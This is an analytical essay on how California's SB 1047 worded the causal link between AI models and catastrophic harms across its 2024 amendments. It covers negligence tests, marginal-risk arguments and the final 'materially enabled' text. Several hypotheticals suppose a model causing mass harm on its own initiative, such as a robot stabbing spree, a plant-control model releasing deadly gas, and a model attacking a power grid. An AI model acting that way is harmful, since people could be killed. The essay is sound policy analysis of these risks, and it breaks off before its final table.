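# How California's SB 1047 defined the harms an AI model causes: from "significantly more difficult" to "materially enabled"

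## The bill and its first test: harms "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 proposal to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes their models might help cause. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2024), the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators had amended the text ten times by then, so any description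 of what the bill would have done should give the date of the version it describes.

The bill applied to developers who trained a "covered model", which the spring texts defined as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or one likely to perform as well as a model trained on that much computing power in 2024. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), which analysed the bill for a hearing on 2 April, that the largest existing models had probably used about a tenth as much. Developers would have had to protect the model from theft, keep the means to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the finished model. They would also have had to hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use it to cause a "critical harm": mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage caused in certain ways, or something comparably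 severe. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the final version also required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers.

Computing power was only a proxy for danger, though. A very large model can be harmless, so the bill also needed to sort models by the harm they could cause. That standard is hard to word because a model would rarely do the damage alone. A person would release the pathogen or attack the power grid, with help from the model but also from a laboratory, a laptop and a search engine. The bill had to define how much the model must contribute for the law to apply.

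### Causation in ordinary negligence

Courts had long answered a version of that question. Under section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The injured person has to show that the carelessness caused the injury, and the simplest way is to show that the harm would not have happened without the careless act, which is known as the but-for test.

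If a camper leaves a fire burning and it destroys a cabin, the camper's carelessness is a but-for cause, because the cabin would still be standing without the fire. But suppose two campers each leave a fire, the fires merge and destroy the cabin, and either fire alone would have been enough. Each camper can truthfully say that the other fire would have destroyed the cabin anyway, so the but-for test wrongly implies that neither of them caused the loss.

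California juries therefore use a broader test. Under the state's standard civil instruction on causation, number 430, conduct is a cause of harm if it was a "substantial factor" in it. A reasonable person must consider the conduct to have contributed to the harm, and the contribution must be more than remote or trivial, but the conduct need not be the only cause. The two tests usually give the same result, and an optional sentence in the instruction excludes conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when two causes, such as two fires, would each have been enough to cause the harm alone.

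Both tests are applied after a harm, such as the burnt cabin, to decide who might be responsible for it. The spring versions of SB 1047 put the causal question to a developer before any harm had occurred, and perhaps before the model existed. Wiener did expect both kinds of question to arise together in court eventually. The committee listed drafting model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a "hazardous capability" among the tasks of the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created.

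### What "hazardous capability" meant

That term carried the causal test. In the California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024, a hazardous capability was a covered model's capability to enable any of four harms in a way "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The four were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more;
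- damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The phrase "significantly more difficult" was in the bill from the beginning. The policy analyst Dean Ball quoted it in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) the week the bill was introduced, and it stayed in the bill through May.

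A capability is something a model could do. A model could have a hazardous capability even if nobody had ever misused it, and even if the capability would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The definition did not require an actual victim, so neither of the negligence tests applied.

The test was whether the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. "Enable" alone might have covered any assistance, and the difficulty clause was there to exclude slight help. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* gives the example of a model that links a would-be bomb maker to the Wikipedia page on uranium, which doesn't count. A commenter under the blog post *On the Proposed California SB 1047* worried that "hazardous" might cover everything in California's public libraries, then found the clause and took it as the answer.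 Some readers missed or omitted the clause. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter against the bill, presents the definition as exposing developers to liability whenever someone does enough damage with their model, without mentioning whether the model made the damage easier. The torts professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, paraphrased the test as "substantially facilitating" the harms. That is close, but it omits the comparison with causing them without a covered model, which was the first part of the test to cause trouble.

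Under the bill's definition, a harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without "a covered model". The indefinite article made the baseline a world with no covered models at all, in which the attacker still had the internet, textbooks and every smaller AI system. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained why a narrower comparison would fail. Suppose two companies, Acme and Zenith, release equally capable models, and criminals use both to attack critical infrastructure. If the test were whether the crime would have been harder without one particular model, each company would say that the criminals could have used the other's, which is the same problem as with the two campers. Removing all covered models from the comparison takes that excuse away from both.

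It also covers too much. If covered models make all work easier, they make crime easier too. Mowshowitz imagined a model that handles a company's payroll so well that the company can afford to hire someone who then builds a nuclear bomb. He doubted that any court would blame the model, but he wanted the text to rule that out. Ball had made the related point that Apple can't guarantee nobody will use a MacBook for serious harm, since every cybercrime needs a computer. Compared with a world without computers, a MacBook makes cybercrime significantly easier, and any general-purpose tool would look dangerous by the same kind of comparison.

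Another of Ball's examples is weaker than it looks. He had GPT-4 write an email in which a supposed IT director asks the staff of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords, and asked how a developer could ever rule out such help. But GPT-4 probably fell below the 10^26 threshold, as Ball suspected. If so, emails of that quality were already available without a covered model, and a covered model that wrote equally good ones would not have made the harm any easier to cause.

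### Whether anyone could judge it before training

The early texts required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding certified under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. By the end of April, Wiener had recast this as an optional "limited duty exemption", which released the developer from most of the other duties. In a letter of 8 May, SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), ten industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the change a distinction without a difference.

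The industry groups had already told the Judiciary Committee that the scheme was a catch-22, because developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had ruled out the capabilities the tests were meant to find. CalChamber reported its own objection on 3 April, that the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The committee replied that the industry had misread the bill, and that developers only had to determine *whether* they could make the finding. Most probably couldn't, and would then put the safeguards in place and train the model anyway.

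The committee read the text correctly, and its reply refutes the claim that the bill prohibited training. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* nevertheless repeats the objection against the June wording, although the exemption had been optional for weeks by then. The bill did still require developers to make a forecast. Under the April text, a developer had to refrain from training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The developer therefore had to estimate, before the model existed, how much harder it would be to cause a catastrophe without models of its class.

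Ball thought developers could predict a model's scores on coarse benchmarks before training, but not each specific capability. Coarse benchmarks were enough for the exemption, at least. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a developer could claim the exemption before training by showing that its model would be weaker than one that already had an exemption, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Only the few companies at the frontier would have had to make their case without such a comparison, and they could do so after training, using test results. The essay expected the next generation of models to qualify.

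None of this specified how much more difficult "significantly" meant. The committee cited the difficulty clause to show that the bill aimed at very large harms, but did not examine it. It did complain that "reasonable" appeared in so many of the definitions and standards that the bill might be hard to interpret. The industry coalition quoted "significantly more difficult" and did not object to it, though it criticized nearly everything around the phrase, including the fine-tuning by outside experts, the meaning of coming "close" to a hazardous capability, and the "reasonable margin for safety". *Thoughts on SB 1047*, which found the bar for harm somewhat too low, suggested more definite thresholds, such as a model that more than doubles the effectiveness of a competent team of hackers. The bill gave no such figure and did not say whether difficulty meant time, money, skill or the number of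 people needed.

### The argument over marginal risk

The wording reflected a wider dispute about counterfactual uplift, meaning how much easier or more likely a harm becomes with a model than without it. The dispute was most intense over open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should weigh the marginal risk, beyond what closed models and existing tools such as search engines already allow. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. Their argument is appealing because if a would-be poisoner can learn from a model only what he could find in a library, restricting the model prevents no harm and deprives everyone else of its use.

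SB 1047's test already compared how difficult a harm was to cause with and without a covered model, so the dispute was over the baseline for that comparison. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, whom Mowshowitz quoted, started from an FBI figure of about $12.5 billion in reported cybercrime losses for 2023. If 5 percent of criminals used whichever open model was best, that model would feature in some $625 million of damage, more than the bill's $500 million threshold, even if it had not increased the damage at all. Mowshowitz answered that scattered fraud was not on the list of harms, which required attacks on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed autonomously. That answers the fraud example but not the objection to the baseline, because a model that added nothing to what its rivals offered could still fail the test if covered models as a group had made a listed harm easier.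 Charles Foster, another critic, gave a clearer example, in which developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and a third party cheaply combines the two. The example raises the question of why A should be responsible for B's model.

On the other side, a small increase in the probability of harm matters when the possible harm is large enough. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 percent to 1.1 percent (invented numbers), few people would call the attack significantly easier, yet the expected toll would rise by a thousand deaths a year. Small increases also add up across developers, each of which can say that its own share was negligible. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made a related argument to the Judiciary Committee, saying that a system able to help with attacks on critical infrastructure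 needs safeguards whether or not anyone can show in advance that the damage would pass $500 million. Weil went further and wanted developers to pay for the harms their systems cause even where nobody could prove that the dangerous capability had been foreseeable.

The thousand deaths show a real gap in the definition. Because it depended on how hard a harm was to cause, a model that made an attack slightly easier for a very large number of people could fall outside it while adding a good deal of expected harm. But the other camp has the stronger practical argument, since a test that counts every small contribution would also cover search engines. Uplift also has to be measured before anyone can call it small, and in early 2024 there were few controlled trials that could measure it.

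### The baseline of 5 June

In the spring, Mowshowitz had proposed fixing the test by comparing each model with a world that still contains the covered models known to be safe. The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 made a very similar change. It defined a hazardous capability in terms of harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so the baseline now included exempt models.

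An example with invented numbers shows how much this mattered. A small group needs 10 months to prepare an attack with no covered model, 4 months with an exempt covered model, and 3 months with the model under test.

| Baseline | Time without the tested model | Time with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring texts: no covered models | 10 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 5 June text: exempt covered models available | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |

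Seven months out of ten is significant in any ordinary sense of the word, while one month out of four is arguable, even though the model is the same in both rows.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), Mowshowitz was pleased with this part of the amendment and credited Foster with spotting its effect. He wrote that the old comparison could have been absurd, and that the new one measured a model against anything short of the state of the art. This description is slightly inaccurate, because a state-of-the-art model could itself be exempt if it passed testing. *Thoughts on SB 1047* had judged his proposal reasonable but relatively unimportant.

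The new wording was circular. Determining whether a model had a hazardous capability required knowing which models were exempt, but a model qualified for the exemption if its developer could give reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one.

If the 4-month model from the example is not exempt, the baseline is 10 months and the model saves 6 of them, so it has a hazardous capability and does not qualify for the exemption. If it is exempt, it belongs to the baseline and saves no time compared with itself, so it has no hazardous capability and qualifies. Both answers fit the text. Mowshowitz had accepted something like this in his proposal, where two models of similar power would either both have hazardous capabilities or both lack them, but that does not settle which.

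A court would probably have resolved the circularity by taking models in order of release, testing the first against smaller models only and adding it to the baseline if it passed. That works, but it lets small reductions in difficulty accumulate. If six successive models each save one month, the time needed for an attack falls from 10 months to 4, though no single reduction need look significant. The required margin for safety might have stopped this at some point, but nothing in the text specified where.

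The baseline would have risen for another reason. The same amendment removed the clause that covered smaller models of equal performance and confined the bill to models whose computing power cost more than $100 million. Mowshowitz pointed out that as computing gets cheaper, the models outside the bill get stronger. Those models were part of the baseline too, so each year a new covered model would have had to add more for its capabilities to count as hazardous.

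No developer had to work this out, because the wording lasted fifteen days. An analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed eliminating the exemption, and on 20 June legislators replaced the whole test with one about harms "caused or enabled" by a model.

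## June 2024: the change to harms "caused or enabled" by a model

The new wording came from the State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on 18 June 2024. The committee's analysis for the hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), marks the proposed deletions and insertions and gives reasons for most of them. Its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) show that the members sent the amended bill to the Judiciary Committee, with three of them, including the vice chair, not voting. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended text 20 June.

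The amendment deleted "hazardous capability" and put the causal test into the definition of "critical harm", which now meant any of the listed catastrophes "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". A derivative was a copy of a covered model that was unmodified, modified within set limits or combined with other software. The list of catastrophes also changed slightly. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and autonomous conduct by a model now counted if they led to mass casualties, where the old text had required $500 million of damage. The autonomous conduct also had to be something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it.

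### The committee's reasons

One reason for the change was that the committee wanted a single term. The bill had alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms", and it defined the second by pointing to the list under the first. Using one term was fair drafting advice, although "hazardous capabilities" described a model and "critical harms" described events. The committee also summarized the old definition as, in effect, a model's capability "to be used to enable" a listed harm. This summary omits the difficulty clause, which the committee treated separately as an exemption.

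The committee's other reason was that this exemption was too broad and had unintended consequences. When the committee quoted the clause, it left out the baseline that legislators had added thirteen days earlier, although the marked-up bill at the end of the analysis includes it. The baseline could not have stayed in the bill anyway, because it referred to models with a limited duty exemption. The committee was abolishing the limited duty exemption, partly because of the catch-22 that CalChamber had described. It also thought that exemption was inconsistent with the rest of the bill, because it released some models from the bill's duties even though the bill presumed that models above a certain amount of computing power were risky.

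The June changes also removed several phrases that the industry had attacked, including coming "close" to a hazardous capability and a "reasonable margin for safety", along with the duty not to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers now had to assess the finished model before they used or released it. They still had to do some forecasting, because the safety protocol they wrote before training had to provide reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

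### The stabbing robot

As one example of the unintended consequences, the committee said the bill might not cover a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot. The robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife, so the harm would be no more difficult to cause without a covered model.

The example doesn't work as the committee told it. In the text that the committee was amending, harm by a model acting on its own had to reach $500 million. If a court valued each death at $10 million (an assumed figure), the robot would have to kill fifty people. The amendment added mass casualties as an alternative without giving a number, but a spree with a handful of victims would probably fall short of that too. A spree large enough to count would be significantly more difficult for the robot's creator to commit with only a knife.

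The old definition did fit the robot badly in another way, because it described a model "used to enable" a harm, and nobody uses a robot that attacks people on its own initiative. But the list of harms that followed those words included autonomous conduct, and the old duty to refrain from training mentioned misuse by "the covered model itself". A court would probably have read "used to enable" broadly enough to cover the harms on the list.

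The committee was right that the old test had a gap, although the test would have covered its robot example. A better example is a model that runs a chemical plant and opens a valve any operator could have opened, releasing gas that kills hundreds of people. The old test would miss this harm because it would not have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, even though no operator wanted to cause it. How easily a person could have caused a harm matters when a model is helping someone who already intends it, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is when it acts alone.

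### Information that is "otherwise publicly accessible"

Wiener and the sponsors told the committee they had meant the difficulty clause to address information that a model could provide but people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee kept an exclusion for such information. Harms from information that a covered model outputs would not be critical harms "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible".

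The exception for public information is much narrower than the old comparison because it covers only information, not acts. If a model breaks into a utility's network by itself, its developer can no longer answer that human hackers could have done it too. Even if everything a language model produces is information, including the commands it sends to a computer, as the developer might argue, the exact commands for a particular break-in would rarely be public beforehand.

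In one respect the exclusion is broader than what it replaced, because public information can be very hard to find. Suppose a model saves a group of attackers six months by collecting facts from obscure but public technical papers. The old test counted that saving, but under the new one the developer could point out that every fact was publicly accessible. It is unclear whether the assembled plan, which is the more worrying kind of help, was also "otherwise publicly accessible". LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the final text refers to what is accessible to "an ordinary person", but the June text had no such limit.

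The committee called its own solution imperfect and named two flaws. The first was that advanced AI would in effect inherit protections that the internet has under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. That law protects a search engine that links to a user's page of instructions for a weapon, and under the exclusion a model that repeated the page would be outside the bill. The exclusion protected developers less than Section 230 protects websites, though, because it only kept a harm out of SB 1047, whereas Section 230 can defeat a lawsuit altogether. The bill preserved people's rights under other laws, so someone could still sue the developer for negligence.

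The second flaw was that the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI. Suppose one company's model works out a new way to make a pathogen and a user posts it on a forum. The method is now public, so another company's model could repeat it and the resulting harm would fall outside the definition. The first company might also claim the exclusion for later users of its own model, since the June text did not specify when or how the information had to become public. This defect is more serious than the first, because each leak of dangerous information from a model would have narrowed the bill's coverage, when the bill was meant to prevent such leaks. Wiener promised to keep working with the committee on a narrow exemption for information.

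### How much help counts as enabling

The old clause applied only to harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The amended bill neither qualified nor defined "enabled," which in ordinary English can mean either made possible or merely made easier.

"Enabled" probably covers weaker contributions to a harm than "caused" does. Courts try to give each word of a law some effect, and "caused" already covers contributions that are substantial factors in a harm. The drafters must also have thought that a model could "enable" a harm by giving help that was available elsewhere, because they excluded public information. If "enabled" meant "made possible", there would have been nothing to exclude, since information that anyone can find elsewhere never makes possible a harm that was impossible before. That reading would also make the test very strict. People built chemical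 weapons and attacked power grids before there were covered models, so a developer could say that its model had enabled almost nothing.

This would again cover Mowshowitz's hypothetical payroll model, whose savings paid for a nuclear bomb. The savings helped cause the harm, and the exclusion for public information doesn't apply because payroll records aren't public. The table compares the two tests, assuming in each case that the harm is large enough to count.

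| Case | Spring test: significantly more difficult without a covered model | 20 June test: caused or enabled, unless by public information |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats instructions that are easy to find online | Not covered | Not covered |
| A model saves a group six months by assembling obscure public facts | Covered | Unclear |
| A model running a plant opens a valve that any operator could have opened | Probably not covered | Covered |
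| A payroll model frees money for a weapon | Arguably covered | Arguably covered |

The June text had another limit, since it required a developer to hold a model back only if the risk was "unreasonable". Few judges would call the payroll risk unreasonable. A judge might also have considered how much a model added to existing dangers, which would have restored the old comparison. But nothing in the text required this, and developers would have had to guess whether judges would do it.

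The committee's drafting made the guess harder. The ban on release applied to models that could "cause or enable" a critical harm, while the duties to assess a model and install safeguards mentioned only "causing" one. Since a critical harm was by definition already "caused or enabled" by a covered model, the ban, read literally, covered enabling a harm that some covered model had enabled. The old definition of a reportable safety incident also included autonomous behaviour that "materially increases the risk" of a hazardous capability being used, and the committee struck those words. The definition still began by requiring that an incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, but that word concerns whether the increase can be proved more than how large it is.

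### Responsibility for what other people do

The ban on release had previously concerned the risk that "an individual may be able to use" a model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The new wording refers instead to the model or its derivative causing or enabling the harm. The committee also replaced "refrain" with a plain prohibition. It had looked up "refrain" in Merriam-Webster, found a definition about resisting a passing impulse, and worried that the word would only require developers to try their best not to release a dangerous model.

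Adding derivatives to the definition mattered most for models that other people modify. The original developer remained responsible until someone fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety under all fine-tuning below that threshold. It cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It also cited guidance from OpenAI that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, fine-tuning can alter a model with one 65-millionth of the original amount of data. In response, the committee let the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold from 2027.

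CalChamber had told the committee that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer "could not foresee, let alone block" every conceivable use. *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024) reported that Y Combinator, a startup investor writing on behalf of dozens of AI businesses, was also most concerned that the bill regulated developers and not the people who misuse their models.

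CalChamber also wrongly complained that liability would fall "automatically" on the developer. The bill required reasonable safeguards, and its definition of "reasonable assurance" made clear that certainty was not required. Under the June text, courts could award damages or order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee also kept a list of factors for the model jury instructions, including whether following the safety protocol "might plausibly have avoided" the harm. That factor is close to ordinary negligence because it compares what happened with what might have happened if the developer had been more careful, not with what would have happened if covered models didn't exist.

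But the critics were right that developers had to anticipate what strangers would do with their models. A developer who publishes a model can't supervise everyone who fine-tunes it, and the word "enabled" set no minimum for how much the original model had to contribute to the harm an altered version caused.

### The text of 3 July and its readers

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, and legislators amended it again the next day. The causal wording seems to have survived. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July text as barring commercial or public use of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable a critical harm". Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by an opponent of the bill, criticized the revision for doing little beyond setting the $100 million threshold, which was already in the text of 5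 June. Neither summary mentions the exclusion for public information, so they are weak evidence on whether it stayed the same.

Foley & Lardner sensibly advised developers who license their models to make sure that licensees could not retrain them to have "hazardous capabilities", though that term had been removed in June. The firm also listed a duty to prevent third parties from creating a derivative model to cause critical harm, which closely follows wording that the Assembly committee had marked for deletion. It noticed that the new ban did not mention private use. A company that kept a model in-house might therefore have escaped the ban even if the model could do serious damage by itself, as in the chemical plant case.

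Context Fund called the definition of "critical harm" ambiguous and warned that developers would face criminal liability for signing a statement that depended on it, with no limit on time or on the uses of the model. This overstates the danger, because perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false. But the objection had some merit. The June text required a senior officer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms the model and its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable", and an honest officer with good lawyers could still have been unsure what to write.

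Other opponents kept attacking the spring wording. In mid-August, Gillmore quoted dozens of business groups, including CalChamber, who complained that developers could not determine whether a model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. The bill had not required developers to determine that for eight weeks. The AI company Anthropic sent Wiener more detailed objections in July, and in August legislators changed "enabled" to "materially enabled".

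## August 2024: the change to "caused or materially enabled"

The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 on 15 August 2024 to approve the bill with amendments. FastDemocracy dates the amended text to 19 August and further floor amendments to 22 August. Nathan Calvin explained the 15 August amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence. They also limited the bill to harms "caused or materially enabled by a developer".

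Calvin did not mention that "enabled" was also becoming "materially enabled" in the main definition of critical harm. The evidence on when that happened conflicts, but the change most likely came in the text of 19 August. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, apparently published on 20 August, quotes "caused or materially enabled" from the main definition and points out that "materially" is new. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which the sponsors seem to have posted around 19 August, still has "caused or enabled" there and uses "materially enabled" only in an exclusion, which would suggest that legislators made the change on 22 August. But parts of the summary probably came from an older draft, because its list of harms omits mass casualties from cyberattacks, which legislators had added in June. LegiPlex shows "caused or materially enabled" in the main definition in both the text of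 22 August and the enrolled text, the final version that went to the governor.

### Who asked for "materially"

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. The list did not include the change to "caused or materially enabled", although Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was behind many of the August amendments. The company did request two other changes to the definition of critical harm. It wanted to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, and to delete the "vague catch-all" for other harms of comparable severity, but the final definition has neither change.

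The closest wording in the letter to "materially enabled" is in Anthropic's proposal that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that "materially contributed" to the event. The proposal ties the harm to a defect in the plan, whereas the bill ties it to the model. Suppose a model gives terrorists a great deal of help because of a weakness that no reasonable testing would have found. The model has materially enabled the attack, but no defect in the plan contributed to it. The developer would not be liable under Anthropic's proposal, and probably not under the final bill either, because it had taken reasonable care.

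The letter also argued for treating AI differently from other tools because developers can train a model to refuse. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. This answers Ball's MacBook example better than any measure of contribution could, since the laptop may have contributed as much to the attack as a model would.

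Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It approved of making developers share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks. Its remaining concerns included audits, injunctions and the deadline for reporting incidents. It did not comment on the causal wording. Calvin credited the amendments in general to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, so it is unclear who proposed the word.

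### The final definition

The enrolled text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines critical harm as any of the listed harms "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". The new word, "materially", matters more for some of these harms than for others. A cyberattack counts only if a model conducts it or provides "precise instructions" for it, which excludes general advice to hackers, however useful. The clause on autonomous conduct covers only damage done by the model itself. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the catch-all for other grave harms, the list doesn't specify what the model must have done, so "materially enabled" is the only test of whether it helped enough to count.

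The bill did not define "materially" or "enabled". Mowshowitz took "materially enabled" to mean making a significant contribution that provides the means for the harm, and thought courts would probably have read "enabled" alone the same way. He added that the contribution had to be "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". But a contribution can be significant without being counterfactually important if something else would have provided the same means.

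"Materially" also refers only to the size of a contribution, so Mowshowitz's payroll model would still have materially enabled the nuclear bomb if the company could not have paid for the bomb without the savings. The developer's better defence is that it took reasonable care, since nobody would expect a developer testing payroll software to foresee a bomb.

The enrolled text did not use the new phrase everywhere, and it asked about different contributions in different places:

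| Provision | Contribution in question | Link to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of critical harm | The model or a derivative | Caused or materially enabled |
| Exclusion for developers | The developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model | Caused or materially enabled |
| Ban on use or release | The model or a derivative | Will cause or materially enable |
| Testing procedure | The model or a derivative | Causing or enabling |
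| Civil penalties for harm | The developer's violation | Causes |

The testing procedure, which every safety protocol had to include, kept the June wording. This was more likely an oversight than a deliberate choice to test for more than the law forbade, though such a choice would make sense. Just before release, the developer had to assess only whether the model was reasonably capable of "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm, and the bill defined a critical harm as one that a model had at least materially enabled. The definition of a safety protocol also kept "causing or enabling", but there the phrase refers to the creation of derivatives.

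The penalty clause set a stricter causal test than the definition. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for a harm only if the developer's violation "causes" it, although an imminent threat to public safety was also enough. If a developer skipped its annual audit and criminals then misused its model in a way no audit would have prevented, the model might have materially enabled the harm, but the missing audit would not have caused it. Mowshowitz wrote that harms count only if the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled them, which is closer to the penalty clause than to the definition.

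### Information an ordinary person could find

Three exclusions follow the main definition. The one for public information now applies if the information is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model" or a derivative. In June the Assembly's privacy committee had worried that information online might itself have come from an advanced AI. Under the final text, a developer can't use the exclusion by showing that a rival's covered model gives the same answer. The text is less clear about an answer that a user has posted on a forum. A forum isn't a covered model, so read literally, the exclusion would cover the posted answer, though a court might still treat the covered model as its source.

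Smaller AI systems still counted as other sources. Mowshowitz thought these included every model that existed in August 2024. As models below the bill's thresholds improved, they would have given ordinary people access to more information, so the exclusion would have covered more.

The reference to an ordinary person was meant to settle the case of a model that assembles a plan from obscure papers. Calvin wrote that the "expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make and release a bioweapon would be a critical harm. This is a better reading than one that would excuse the developer because anyone can download the papers. The exclusion concerns the information the model outputs, which here is the finished plan, and an ordinary person could not find that elsewhere. The bill would still have been clearer if it had said that being able to download the parts is not enough for the exclusion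 to apply.

A harm that falls outside the exclusion isn't automatically a critical harm, because the exclusion depends on what an ordinary person could find, while the main definition depends on how much the model helped the actual attacker. If a model gives a virologist an attack plan that an ordinary person could not have found, the exclusion doesn't apply. But if the virologist could have written the same plan in a weekend, saving that time hardly amounts to materially enabling the attack. The same plan might materially enable an attack by a novice.

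The exclusion's ordinary-person standard could also disadvantage developers of useful models. Most people can't write a computer virus, but many programmers can, so the exclusion would rarely protect the developer of a model that codes as well as a competent programmer. Legislators could have excluded anything a human expert can produce, but that would have exempted the bioweapon plan too. The bill's other limits do more to protect developers of coding models, because a cyberattack must hit critical infrastructure and cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

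### Models combined with other software

The bill also excludes harms that arise when someone connects a covered model to other programs or AI systems, if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause the harm. This addresses Foster's example of a third party who combines developer A's safe model with developer B's unsafe one. If B's model could do the damage equally well alone, A is not responsible for it.

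The wording is clumsy because it refers only to the other software's ability to cause harm. Suppose a covered model attacks a power grid by itself while connected to a harmless program that keeps a log. The model has contributed nothing to that ability in the logging program, so the exclusion would literally apply. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, especially since the bill required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

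### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The remaining exclusion concerns the developer's role in causing a harm, rather than the model's. It removes harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable through its "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative. Because the list includes storage, a developer whose carelessly guarded model is stolen can't avoid responsibility by arguing that it never released the model.

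Calvin illustrated the exclusion with the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe covered model into a highly dangerous one. If the actor could "just as easily" have made a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the original didn't help, the original developer would not be responsible under ordinary tort law. He wrote that the amendment clarified that the bill was not meant to override that standard.

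His conclusion is right for the case he describes, but that case is easy. A covered model costs more than $100 million to train, so few bad actors could make a comparable model themselves. The example fits better if the dangerous skill is a narrow one that a small model could also learn. If starting from the developer's model saves the actor three months of work, making a dangerous model from scratch is possible but not as easy. A court would have to decide whether three months is material, which is much the same question as whether it was "significant" under the spring test.

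The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* connects the exclusion to the but-for test from negligence law. It predicts that judges will often ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway, or would not have done so without the developer's activities. These questions can have different answers. Someone with enough patience to study chemistry for five years could perhaps make a weapon without a model, but would never have tried. The developer's act is a cause in this case because the but-for test depends on what the person *would* have done, but it would not be a cause under a test of what the person *could* have done.

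On the sponsors' reading, the August amendment restored the comparison that legislators had removed in June, but with a different baseline. The spring text compared the actual world with one that had no covered models. The but-for test compares it with one that lacks only a single developer's act and still has every rival's model.

### When two models would each have been enough

That difference determines the outcome for Acme and Zenith, the companies with equally capable models in Mowshowitz's spring example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group will attempt an attack only if it can prepare in six months or less. Preparation takes 10 months without a covered model and 3 months with either company's model. The table shows whether each test would connect Acme to the attack. The substantial-factor test requires only a contribution that is more than remote or trivial.

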